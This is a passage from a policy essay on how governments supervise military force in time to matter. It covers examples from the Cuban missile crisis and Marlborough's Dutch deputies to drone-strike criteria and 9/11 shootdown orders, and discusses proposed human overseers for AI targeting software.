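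On the same day, another American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, got lost near the North Pole and flew over eastern Siberia. It was on a routine mission to collect air samples for detecting Soviet nuclear tests, which ExComm had not thought to suspend. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and the Air Force in Alaska sent up its own fighters, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles, to protect it. McNamara and Kennedy learned of the flight only after the U-2 had left Soviet airspace. ExComm could have cancelled such flights days earlier, but it had no chance to intervene once the pilot was lost.

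American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. McNamara had explained the procedure to Kennedy on 24 October, and Washington had sent it to Moscow, but surviving Soviet submariners said the message never reached them. American officials did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard B-59, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. He said that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling on the submarine, calmed Savitsky down. Other Soviet submariners doubt that Savitsky gave such an order. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger later, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. He described what a captain might have done by instinct but did not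 report an order to use the torpedo. The popular claim that three officers voted on a launch and only Arkhipov refused has even weaker support, because it rests mainly on retellings of Orlov's story.

It is well established that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and that the Americans harassed it without knowing this, but it is less clear how close the crew came to firing. A few exhausted men out of contact with both capitals would have made that decision, and ExComm could influence it only by changing the rules for the destroyers beforehand.

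### Written criteria for strikes outside battlefields

Johnson's guests graded targets on a sheet of paper, but they had no published standard for which grades were good enough. In May 2013 President Barack Obama issued written criteria for drone strikes and other attacks on suspected terrorists outside areas the government considered active war zones. Officials had to show that the person posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and that capture was not feasible. They also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not hurt civilians. Senior officials from several departments reviewed each nomination, and the president made the decision when they disagreed or the target was American.

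The process was deliberately slow. In 2015 *The Intercept* published a leaked Pentagon study of strikes conducted in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 under an earlier version of the procedure. Approval took 58 days on average, and forces then had 60 days to strike. The committee could therefore examine who the target was and what threat they posed, but someone else had to decide weeks later whether the target was in a particular car and if any children were present.

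The criteria did not make the information reliable. In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two hostages held by al-Qaeda. Officials had watched the compound for hundreds of hours and seen no sign of either man.

President Donald Trump replaced Obama's guidance in 2017. Washington approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose the individual targets under it. Trump dropped the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans. He kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the general standard, although some country plans accepted a lower standard for adult men. In October 2022 President Joe Biden resumed White House approval of individual targets, with exceptions for self-defence. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump, back in office, had again loosened the limits and given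 commanders more freedom to choose targets.

The replacement for Biden's rules is known mostly from press reports. From September 2025 American forces also attacked boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. After a classified briefing that October, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told her that they did not need to identify the people on board before striking. Attacks of this kind leave no role for a committee that approves named individuals, though a committee that approves types of target could still have a role if it set the evidence needed to treat a boat as a target.

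Written criteria give later reviewers a standard to compare a strike with. However, they bind a president only as long as that president wants, and each of the last three presidents changed them.

### Huntington against Cohen

Officers who resented the Tuesday lunches could find support in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He thought that civilians control an army best by setting its goals and leaving it to run military operations, which he called "objective control". Professional officers who have their own sphere stay out of politics, he argued, and they know more about fighting than politicians do. The opposite approach, "subjective control", increases the power of particular civilian groups over the military, which can draw officers into political quarrels.

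Eliot Cohen, a military historian, disagreed in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals closely, including on technical matters, and sometimes overruled them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the politician has the last word. In his view, there is no clear line between ends and means in war, because a tactical choice can change the political result. Bombing an airfield near Hanoi was a technical matter for a pilot, but President Johnson had to consider that it might lead to war with China.

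Cohen thinks Johnson and McNamara fussed over details in Vietnam but failed to make their generals defend the overall strategy, although the war is often cited against him. The figures for South Vietnam support his view. Clodfelter reports that half of the eight million tons of bombs the United States dropped in Southeast Asia over nine years fell on South Vietnam, its own ally, where commanders faced few political restrictions. Some of those bombs killed villagers and helped the guerrillas recruit. Johnson chose flight routes in the North and gave less attention to the larger campaign in the South, which was undermining his aims.

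Huntington still has a point about competence and time: few politicians have Churchill's ability, and even a gifted one can't question a pilot who has fifteen seconds to decide. But civilians can ask Cohen's kind of questions before or after an attack. In 1965, McNamara could have asked how many tons of supplies the enemy needed each day, and the answer would have been more useful to him than control over flight routes.

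### Approving the limits of an AI system

A council that tried to approve every target proposed by software would soon run out of time. If each target took ten minutes, the council could review twelve during a two-hour Tuesday lunch. At that rate, reviewing the 1,000 or more targets that American forces reportedly hit on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign would have taken a week of continuous meetings.

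A council can still decide which kinds of target a system may propose or attack, and where. Ministers might allow it to engage missiles heading for a ship but not vehicles in a city, or require separate approval for any target near a school. They can also set the acceptable risk to civilians and when permission expires.

Such limits need more precision than Johnson's did. The White House told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, and according to Parks, subordinates who feared the consequences of an incident soon treated this as a ban. Software follows the limit as its developers code it, which may be stricter or looser than the ministers intended. Someone has to turn "near certainty" into a test a machine can apply, perhaps a 95% confidence score, but that score is worth little if the system is often wrong when it reports it. The council should therefore approve the test itself,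 after seeing how often the system makes mistakes under realistic conditions.

A council also needs to ask which activities it has left out. ExComm supervised ships at the quarantine line while a scheduled air-sampling flight nearly caused a clash over Siberia. A modern council might set careful limits on an autonomous weapon but never hear about the software that supplies its target data.

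## Supervisors placed beside the commander

President Kennedy's advisers could not help a pilot lost over Siberia, because they heard about him too late. A government can reduce that kind of delay by sending a supervisor to live with the army. The supervisor hears the news when the commander does and can answer within the hour, without waiting for a courier or a committee in the capital.

### The Dutch field deputies

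The Dutch Republic used such supervisors for more than a century. Its governing assembly, the States General, sent "field deputies" on campaign. Most were members of the assembly or of the Council of State, which ran military affairs. They inspected the troops, enforced discipline and organised supplies. They are best known from the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), in which England, the Republic and Austria fought Louis XIV's France.

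In 1702 the Republic accepted an Englishman, the future Duke of Marlborough, as commander of the combined Anglo-Dutch field army. He had never led a large army, and the Dutch feared that he would put English interests first, so they limited his powers in twelve articles. He had to plan operations with the senior Dutch general and needed both his and the deputies' agreement for every decision. He could give orders to Dutch troops only through their senior officers. The deputies also had a veto in the army's council of war. According to the National Army Museum, the Dutch government kept a further veto over the use of its troops outside the Low Countries, a decision that could usually wait for an answer from The Hague.

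The arrangement worked worst in the summer of 1705. Winston Churchill, a descendant of Marlborough, describes that campaign in his biography of the duke (transcribed by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2024). In July Marlborough broke through the Lines of Brabant, a long belt of French fortifications, by hiding his plan from the Dutch. "I was forced to cheat them into this action", he wrote to a colleague in London. At the end of the month he tried to cross the river Dyle, after fifteen or twenty generals had debated the plan for days. The French seemed to know where he was coming. Part of the army was already across when the Dutch generals objected. They gave their opinions one at a time while the French approached, and Marlborough called his men back.

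Marlborough asked the Dutch government for more freedom and got a compromise that let him make two or three marches without calling a council of war. He still could not fight a serious engagement unless both the deputies and Overkirk, the Dutch commander, agreed. Three marches totaling 33 miles brought him close to the French army near Waterloo. On the morning of 18 August he found it behind a small river, the Yssche, and judged his own army to be at least a third stronger.

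Overkirk agreed to attack. At about noon Marlborough asked the deputies for their consent, and they said they wanted to hear from their generals first. In Churchill's account, the generals argued for about two hours. General Slangenberg, Marlborough's bitterest critic, complained that nobody had told him of the plan before he arrived. The generals then asked to inspect the ground, which took the rest of the day. The French were digging in, and the allies never attacked.

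The next day, Marlborough sent a letter of complaint to the States General and wrote to the English minister Robert Harley that "our friends" would not let him attack. The National Archives in London holds both letters.

Historians who have used Dutch sources describe the attack as less promising. Marlborough had sent his brother through a forest with a large force to get round the French, but the force had to turn back. The deputies called their council at about five o'clock, when Marlborough's own wing was still not ready. Lord Orkney, one of his senior British generals, opposed the attack as firmly as Slangenberg did. Even Marlborough's chaplain, who blamed Slangenberg for holding up the guns, wrote that the guns did not arrive until four. The deputies may therefore have blocked an attack that was already too late.

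In both versions, the deputies relied on the generals' judgement. They were in the right place and had the authority to stop the attack, but they didn't trust themselves to assess a river crossing. Some of the officers they asked disliked the commander, who had deceived them a month earlier.

The deputies caused no such delay at Ramillies on 23 May 1706. Allied scouts met French cavalry at about eight in the morning. By ten, according to HistoryNet, Marlborough, Overkirk and the deputies had ridden forward together to look. Marlborough ordered the army into battle formation at eleven, so any consent he needed can't have taken much more than an hour. There was less to argue about because the ground was open, the French had come out to fight, and Slangenberg had lost his command. The allied guns opened fire at one, and the allies won in under four hours.

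### Were the deputies obstructive?

Older English histories treated the deputies as timid civilians who held back a genius. George Edmundson wrote in *History of Holland* that their interference "marred" the campaign of 1703. Winston Churchill counted six or seven occasions when the Dutch threw away a great chance.

Some of these charges blame the deputies for objections that came from Dutch generals. In August 1702 the two armies passed close to each other, and Marlborough wanted to fight. The military historian David Chandler blamed the deputies for stopping him. *Marlborough and the Field Deputies* (2010), a blog post based on two standard Dutch histories, attributes the objection to the Earl of Athlone, then the senior Dutch general. In 1703 the deputies refused to approve an attack on the Lines of Brabant because the Dutch generals opposed it.

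Stansfield (2010), in *Early modern systems of command*, criticises British military historians for praising Marlborough at the expense of his allies and for neglecting Dutch sources. He quotes the historian John Hattendorf, who notes that the Dutch supplied the most troops under Marlborough's command, paid the largest share of the costs and controlled the army's logistics. The Dutch historian Olaf van Nimwegen finds that cooperation was very successful except in the autumn of 1703 and the second half of 1705. In 1704 one deputy arranged food, fodder and safe passage for the 450-kilometre march that led to Marlborough's victory at Blenheim.

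The newer view is more convincing about motives. A defeat in Brabant could have opened the Republic to invasion, while the sea protected England. Refusing a risky battle was the kind of political judgement the States General had sent the deputies to make. But the procedure was still slow, and on the Yssche a few hours were enough to decide the matter.

### Checking loyalty and checking judgement

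The Dutch worried mainly that Marlborough would take too many risks, while revolutionary France worried that its generals would change sides. In April 1793 the war minister and four members of the National Convention, the elected assembly, came to arrest General Dumouriez, who commanded the French army in Belgium. Although the four members had full legal authority, Dumouriez controlled the soldiers, and he handed all five men to the Austrians before defecting to them himself.

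That month the Convention began posting several of its members to each army with almost unlimited powers. These "representatives on mission" could suspend or arrest a general, name a temporary replacement and requisition supplies. They could act fast. In November 1793 two of them, Saint-Just and Le Bas, learned that ten thousand soldiers near Strasbourg had no shoes. They ordered the city to take shoes from its aristocrats and have the shoes on the road by ten the next morning.

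Representatives also promoted talented officers. At the siege of Toulon, they gave command of the artillery to an unknown captain, Napoleon Bonaparte, and supported his plan despite his general's doubts. Their military judgement was less reliable when they directed battles. At Wattignies in October 1793, according to General Jourdan's later account, the representative Lazare Carnot insisted on a frontal attack that failed with heavy losses. The French won the next day after moving troops to one flank. Carnot's admirers credited him with that move, but historians still disagree about whether it was his.

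Treating poor judgement as disloyalty was dangerous because it gave officers good reason to tell representatives whatever they wanted to hear. General Houchard beat an allied army at Hondschoote in September 1793 but did not pursue it closely. The government took this as a sign of treason, and he went to the guillotine in November.

The Soviet commissar system began with a clearer division between the two kinds of supervision. In 1918 the Red Army needed thousands of former tsarist officers, whom the Bolsheviks did not trust, so it paired commanders with political commissars. The commander wrote an order and the commissar countersigned it. Under Leon Trotsky's rules of April 1918, the commissar vouched by signing that the order had a military rather than a counter-revolutionary purpose. A commissar who only thought the order unwise was supposed to let it through and report his objection to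 his superiors. He could hold it back only if he had good reason to suspect treason.

In practice, a man who could be shot for the commander's treason did not keep to such a fine distinction. The government also kept changing its mind about whether it needed him:

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Commissars countersign orders | Civil war, with former tsarist officers in command |
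| From 1925 | Gradual move to single command | More commanders belong to the Communist Party |
| May 1937 | Dual command returns | Stalin's purge of the officer corps |
| August 1940 | Single command returns | Poor performance in the war against Finland |
| July 1941 | Dual command returns | Heavy defeats after the German invasion |
| October 1942 | Dual command ends | The battle of Stalingrad, with more trust in commanders |

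Stalin brought commissars back when he feared disloyalty and removed them when divided command was causing defeats. The Crimean disaster of May 1942 had recently shown the danger of divided command. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, was there as the high command's representative, and he bullied the front's commander, General Kozlov, and interfered with his plans. When the Germans attacked, the front collapsed within two weeks and lost well over 100,000 men. Mekhlis blamed Kozlov, and Stalin replied that Mekhlis was behaving like an outside observer with no responsibility for the front.

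After October 1942, a regimental commander no longer needed a second signature to move his guns, but political supervision continued. Commissars became deputies to the commanders, responsible for morale and political education, and a senior party figure still sat on the military council of each large formation.

Trotsky's rule is still useful because checking a commander's loyalty and checking the commander's military decisions require different people and different powers. A political appointee with little military knowledge can check whether the commander is obeying the government, and rarely has to stop an order. Anyone checking whether an attack is wise must understand it about as well as the commander does, and must do so before the moment to attack has passed.

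### Red cards in the air operations centre

Modern coalitions place national supervisors in the headquarters that runs the air campaign. Each contributing country can appoint a "red card holder", usually a senior officer, who may withhold that country's aircraft from a strike. Governments give their red card holders written limits, which may be stricter than the coalition's rules, and tell them which cases to refer home. This authority is separate from the target approvals that allied leaders gave from their capitals during the Kosovo war.

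For planned strikes, the coalition's staff match targets with aircraft in a cycle that typically takes about three days. The red card holder and a national lawyer read the plan, compare each target with their country's rules and ask for more information. If they object, the planners can change the weapon or the timing, give the target to another country's aircraft or cancel the strike. For a target that has just appeared, the red card holder may have only minutes to look at live video and listen to the discussion in the operations room.

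A red card therefore has a narrower effect than a field deputy's veto. If the Dutch deputies refused, Marlborough lost the use of most of his army and could not fight. When a small country withholds two jets, American jets may carry out the strike an hour later, so the refusal keeps the country's own forces out of the strike but does not necessarily protect the people at the target.

Governments rarely publish how often their officers refuse or how long they take to do so. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because planners learn what each country will refuse and stop proposing it, much as the Joint Chiefs left targets off Johnson's list. If no officer ever uses the red card, it may be working perfectly or having no effect.

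The officer also depends on other people's information. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had a red card holder in the coalition's operations centre who could have refused the mission, but who had few ways to find out independently how many people lived nearby. A Dutch inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American information.

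Even people inside the operations centre can be slow to act. In September 2016 coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. Russian officers telephoned the centre to warn the staff, but the caller waited for his usual contact. According to the American investigation, 27 minutes passed before he delivered the message, and 15 of the 37 strikes took place in that time. Once the staff understood the warning, they stopped the attack within minutes.

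### Lawyers beside the targeting officer

A military lawyer works in the commander's headquarters but usually cannot veto the commander's decisions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States has not joined the protocol but also provides legal advisers to its commanders.

The lawyer first checks whether the target is a lawful military objective, then judges proportionality, which means whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The lawyer also checks whether another weapon, angle or time of day would reduce the harm, and whether the rules of engagement allow the strike. The commander then decides. The process can take days for a bridge or a few minutes for a vehicle, and the lawyer can work quickly only if analysts have already estimated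 the blast area and the number of people inside it.

A lawyer's advice may carry great weight without being binding. In October 2001 the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote in *The New Yorker* that American forces had not fired on a building thought to shelter Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, because a military lawyer advised against it. Accounts of that night differ, and it is unclear how much the lawyer's advice affected the decision.

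More recent events show how little protection the adviser has. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to presidential orders. That November, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at U.S. Southern Command had questioned the legality of the strikes on alleged drug boats and that more senior officials had overruled him. If the report is right, he learned of the operation in time and understood the legal issue, but had no authority to stop it.

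### Overseers for units that use AI

A military unit that uses AI to find targets could have its own supervisor with the technical skill to notice when the software is failing. So far governments have mostly created such posts higher up. In 2021 the U.S. National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended a senior official for responsible AI in each armed service. Britain's defence ministry told its main organisations in 2024 to appoint similar officers. These officials can set standards, but they won't be with a brigade when its software starts to confuse ambulances with troop carriers.

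Company engineers work beside some American staffs that use Maven, the targeting software. They know the system well and can often fix a fault on the same day. But their employer wants to sell more software, and their job is to make the system useful to the commander. An independent overseer would need the same access to the system but would have to work for a different employer.

In a headquarters that has hours or minutes for each target, an overseer could plausibly meet all four conditions for effective supervision. They would learn of a problem from the system's logs and from the officers using it. To understand the problem, they would need the test results, the age of the data behind each proposal, and enough training to judge how far to trust the system's confidence scores. The government would have to give them written authority to suspend the system. They would also need a control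 that suspends it directly, not just a telephone number for the vendor.

Checking every proposed target quickly would take many overseers. If one overseer spends two minutes on each target and a hundred proposals arrive together, the last one waits more than three hours. Checking them all within ten minutes would take 20 overseers, and filling one post day and night takes about five people, so the unit would need about a hundred. Two minutes is also too short to discover that a building labelled as a barracks on the map is a clinic.

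The overseer would do better to watch the system than each target. They could check a random sample every hour, compare the results with other evidence and suspend one type of target if the errors pass an agreed limit. This would catch a common fault within hours, though it could still miss a rare one.

No overseer can keep up with a destroyer's missile defences or with hundreds of drones attacking at once. Adding a second person to a fifteen-second decision would take time the captain needs. An operator with a stop button faces the same time limit. In these cases, the overseer can do useful work before the engagement by checking how the crew has configured the system and whether it has been tested in similar conditions.

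Supervisors who live with a unit may come to think like its members. The Dutch deputy Sicco van Goslinga joined Marlborough's army in 1706 and once shared the duke's cloak as a blanket. At Oudenarde in 1708 he sent a Dutch division into battle on his own initiative. At Malplaquet the next year he helped lead attacks on the French defences and had a horse shot under him. He was brave and useful, but helping to lead the attacks left him badly placed to decide whether they should stop. The allies won, but the Dutch infantry suffered terrible losses, and for years critics at home blamed him for agreeing to the battle.

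Civilian regulators have tried to prevent this kind of capture. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally moves them after seven years at most. They work at the plant every day but report to the commission, which pays them. American aviation regulators, by contrast, let Boeing employees carry out many safety checks for them. A congressional inquiry into the crashes of the 737 MAX found in 2020 that this had created conflicts of interest. Overseers in military units should therefore have an outside employer and a fixed term, and the commander should have no say in their promotion.

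A supervisor's post can be abolished even if an outside body employs the supervisor. In 2022 the Pentagon announced that it would place specialists in preventing civilian harm in its major commands. In 2025, according to press reports, its new leaders moved to close much of the programme. A legislature can make such posts harder to abolish by writing them into law.

Commanders will object that a second authority confuses their subordinates and lets everyone avoid blame. The history of the commissars supports this objection. France also had trouble with supervisors who disagreed with each other. In December 1793, one pair of representatives gave Lazare Hoche command of two armies on the Rhine front while another pair favoured his rival, Charles Pichegru. The remedy is to keep the supervisor out of tactics. The supervisor might be allowed to suspend the software if its data are out of date,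 it is working in untested conditions, or its errors exceed the limit, but could not stop an attack that the commander plans to carry out without the software.

A version of Trotsky's rule would fit disagreements outside those grounds. The overseer would record an objection and send it to the minister's office, while the commander would go ahead and be responsible for the result. In the 2026 Iran campaign, commanders reportedly set aside automatic alerts about old target records to save time. An overseer with authority to stop strikes based on old data could have delayed those on the affected fixed targets until an analyst checked them, while strikes on missile launchers continued.

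This would still cause some delay. Delaying a strike on a fixed building by an hour usually does little harm, but a launcher may escape in that time, and its next missile may kill people. The government should decide in advance how much delay it accepts for each type of target, and what happens if the overseer does not answer in time. A tired or overloaded overseer will let everything through if silence counts as consent. If it counts as refusal, the commander will want a faster overseer and will probably ask for one who refuses less often.

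## Orders issued in advance

A government that can't answer a commander in time can issue an order beforehand that covers a class of cases. The order has to describe those cases so that the forces can recognise them.

Rules of engagement are the usual form of such an order. Under the American standing rules, whose public part dates from 2005, a unit may defend itself against a hostile act, such as a shot, and against "hostile intent", the threat of imminent force. A few senior officials and commanders may declare a force hostile, after which troops can attack its members on sight. Most campaigns add limits of place and time, such as Johnson's ban on bombing north of the 19th parallel, or a permission that lapses after 30 days unless someone renews it. They also require units to report to their superiors and refer some decisions to them. For example, a pilot who finds a new target beside a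 mosque or a dam may have to ask before attacking it.

A duty to refer works only if commanders can tell when a case has reached the limit. Officers can agree more easily on whether a number is above 30 than on whether a target is "politically sensitive", so armed forces have tried to express the risk to civilians as a number.

### Approval levels that rise with civilian harm

A February 2009 US military instruction sets out five steps for estimating harm to civilians. Analysts first confirm what the target is and whether anything civilian is near it. They then check whether guided weapons in general would keep the damage away from civilians, then whether particular bombs and fuses would, and then how well the nearby buildings would withstand the blast. A strike that passes any of these four checks needs no count of people at risk. If it fails all four, analysts estimate how many civilians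 it would kill or injure, using tables of how many people occupy each type of building by day and by night.

Planners compare the result with a cut-off set for the campaign. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they used an earlier version of the procedure, the cut-off was 30 civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, who had picked targets at the Pentagon, told CBS in 2007 that a strike expected to kill 29 civilians could go ahead, but one expected to kill 30 had to go to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush.

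Suppose planners in 2003, working under the actual cut-off, wanted to bomb a command post beside a block of flats. The flats hold 80 people at night and 30 in the afternoon, and a large bomb would kill half of those at home. A smaller bomb would hit only one corner, where six people live, and would kill three of them.

| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Who decides, at the 2003 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
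| Large bomb at night | 40 | Secretary of Defense or president |
| Large bomb in the afternoon | 15 | Military commander |
| Small bomb in the afternoon | 3 | Military commander |

The casualty cut-off gives planners a reason to strike in the afternoon or use a smaller bomb, because either avoids a wait for approval from Washington. They can also get below the cut-off by assuming that fewer people are at home. The method for estimating casualties leaves out some people, such as passers-by.

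In July 2003 the New York Times reported that commanders had referred to Rumsfeld more than 50 proposed strikes above the threshold for expected civilian deaths, and that he had approved all of them. Planners may have held back weak proposals, or approval may have been a formality. Human Rights Watch found that none of the 50 acknowledged air strikes on Iraqi leaders killed the intended person, partly because the Americans located the leaders by satellite telephone, which gave only a rough position. Applying the threshold did not involve checking whether the target was there.

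### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, the United States already had orders for dealing with a hijacking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3610.01A* (2001), dated 1 June, gave instructions to the Pentagon's command centre and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. But according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the procedures assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to find, that officials would have time to pass requests up the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not crash the aircraft on purpose.

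NORAD's commander may have had more authority on September 11, 2001, than anyone used. According to a declassified paper in the U.S. National Archives, he could declare a force hostile in peacetime, even a civilian one, and order an attack on it. The 9/11 Commission still thought it unlikely that NORAD would have shot down an airliner without word from the White House.

That word came after the last hijacked aircraft, United 93, had crashed. Its passengers had fought back against the hijackers.

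| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | The air defence sector responsible learns of the hijacking |
| 10:10 | Fighter pilots over Washington hear "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage the aircraft |
| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney telephones Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the air defence sector |
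| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots have it |

Cheney was in a shelter under the White House and did not know that the aircraft had crashed. The Secret Service was passing on the aircraft's projected path instead of its position on radar. Cheney's authorisation took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector headquarters in upstate New York.

The sector's officers did not pass the shootdown order to the pilots. Their commander told the 9/11 Commission that he had not understood its ramifications, and two of his senior officers said they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The only order the pilots received was to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Nobody had told them about the hijackings either. When the lead pilot saw the Pentagon on fire, he thought of a Russian missile attack.

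The commission estimated that United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not fought back. NORAD officials insisted that they would have shot it down first. The commission doubted this, with good reason, because the authorisation to shoot reached the sector at least eight minutes after the aircraft's likely arrival.

Other pilots flew under the opposite rule. A general at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, heard through the Secret Service that the White House wanted fighters in the air. He told the pilots who took off from 10:42 onward to fly "weapons free", which meant the lead pilot would decide whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney did not know about these aircraft, and the commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters did.

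A faster order could also have killed the wrong people. At about 10:30, officials in the shelter heard a report of another hijacked aircraft five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to attack what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### Delegation to two generals

Later that month Bush approved new rules. The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* reported that two Air Force generals could now order the destruction of a hijacked airliner as a "last resort". One covered Alaska and the other the 48 contiguous states. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, said that if there was time, "we'd go all the way to the President". A report from that week, archived by Fox News (2015), said the generals could act alone only if they had no time to consult. This was predelegation, which presidents had also used for nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

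After the change, the generals no longer had to wait for a politician, but they still needed practice and had to know which aircraft was hijacked and where it was going. Eberhart admitted that NORAD had rehearsed hijackings of flights from abroad, but not one that began in Boston and ended minutes later in New York.

At a briefing on 27 September, a reporter asked Rumsfeld how the new rules would prevent a mistake (CNN, 2001). Rumsfeld replied that officials did not normally discuss rules of engagement. He said there were many safeguards but did not list them. Secrecy makes the rules harder for hijackers to exploit, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the safeguards are adequate.

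### The German court's refusal

Germany tried to write a similar order into law. In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting the telephone call he wanted. Two years later parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to order an aircraft shot down if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

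The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck this power down, mainly on grounds of human dignity. It reasoned that passengers on a hijacked aircraft can't escape, and that a state that kills them to save people on the ground treats them as objects in its rescue operation. The court rejected the reply that they would die within minutes anyway, because a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one. It also called it an "entirely preposterous fiction" that passengers consent to this risk by boarding.

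The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough. A pilots' association told them that there is a limit to how close an interceptor can get to a suspicious aircraft, and that the hijackers' intentions can usually only be guessed at until the end. Cabin crew explained that messages from the cabin must pass through the cockpit to reach the ground, while the situation on board can change within seconds. The American false alarm over the medical helicopter supports this part of the ruling.

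The court accepted that the state could, in principle, shoot down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, who could save themselves by turning away. It still declared the whole provision void because the federal government lacked the power to pass it.

The ruling leaves a defence minister with no lawful order to give if an airliner is hijacked. In 2007 Franz Josef Jung, then defence minister, said he would order a shoot-down anyway. The court had left open how the criminal law would treat such an order. The choice then rests with one person in the last few minutes, which is what advance orders are meant to avoid. But a law that permits the killing in advance would make an early or mistaken shot easier to order and harder to punish, which is the greater danger when the evidence is as poor as the court heard.

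The act also let the defence minister decide urgent cases that affected several German states, although the constitution gave such decisions to the cabinet. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) ruled that the cabinet had to decide collectively even in an emergency, and it struck down the minister's power the following year (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). Its 2006 judgment had already observed that there would generally be too little time for a cabinet decision.

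Germany has since loosened its rules for drones, which carry no people. According to a government draft published by the Bundestag, the old law barred soldiers helping the police against drones from using weapons, and the defence and interior ministers had to agree before a deployment in a regional emergency. Parliament adopted the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026), an amendment to the same act, on 26 February 2026. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reported that the change let the armed forces take direct action against drones and was meant to speed up the response to a surge in sightings.

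### Cyber operations after 2018

American cyber operations moved from case-by-case approval to advance orders in a single step. In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which became public through the Snowden leak. It required the president's approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, retaliation or serious damage to foreign relations. Several departments reviewed each proposal first. An attack on a foreign server can offend the host country or expose a route that American spies are using, so the departments had reasons to object. In 2016 officials argued for weeks over whether to warn the countries that hosted part of Islamic State's propaganda network before attacking it.

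In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is classified, but officials say it lets the president delegate authority over defined kinds of operation to the Secretary of Defense, who can pass it to U.S. Cyber Command. Other departments still comment, but they find it harder to hold up an operation.

The pace of Cyber Command's operations seems to have risen. Around the 2018 elections, it cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political disinformation, according to The Washington Post. General Paul Nakasone, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2021 that it had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election from foreign threats. The government has published no comparable count for the years before 2018, so people outside government cannot measure any increase. The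 2020 count also does not show whether the operations did any lasting good.

Congress had trouble even getting access to NSPM-13. In December 2019, more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress passed a law requiring the White House to hand over its memoranda on military cyber operations. The Biden administration reviewed the arrangement in 2022, and the trade publication CyberScoop reported that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority.

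A delegation of this kind can be fast enough for operations that take days or weeks to prepare. Officials still choose the target network and decide when to start, so a legislator who can read the rule can ask how they interpreted it. When software responds to an intrusion within a second, the delegation must also cover the software's settings.

### How advance orders fail

The hijacking procedure failed because its writers expected a different kind of hijacker. Adding cases to a rule helps only with those that somebody foresees, and it makes the rule harder to remember under pressure. A general instruction, such as "protect the capital", covers more cases but gives a confused officer less guidance.

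Over time, other orders stop matching what people do. In April 1994 two American fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Helicopters were supposed to switch to a different electronic identification code when they entered the zone, but their crews had not been told. They had used the wrong code for years, and nobody noticed because nothing had gone wrong.

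Militaries can also loosen a limit under pressure. USA Today reported in April 2016 that the Pentagon had begun to accept up to ten expected civilian deaths in some strikes on Islamic State, and had let the general commanding the campaign approve those strikes without going to his superiors. The Israeli military made a larger change within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, letting mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike, according to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. Its usual limit in earlier conflicts had been far lower.

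Commanders can avoid a limit without changing it. In 2021 The New York Times described Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that directed strikes against Islamic State. Former officials said the cell often labelled strikes as self-defence even when the nearest fighting was miles away, which allowed it to skip much of the usual checking. The self-defence exception existed for troops under fire, who can't wait for approval. A minister who read only the main rule would not have known how often the cell used the exception.

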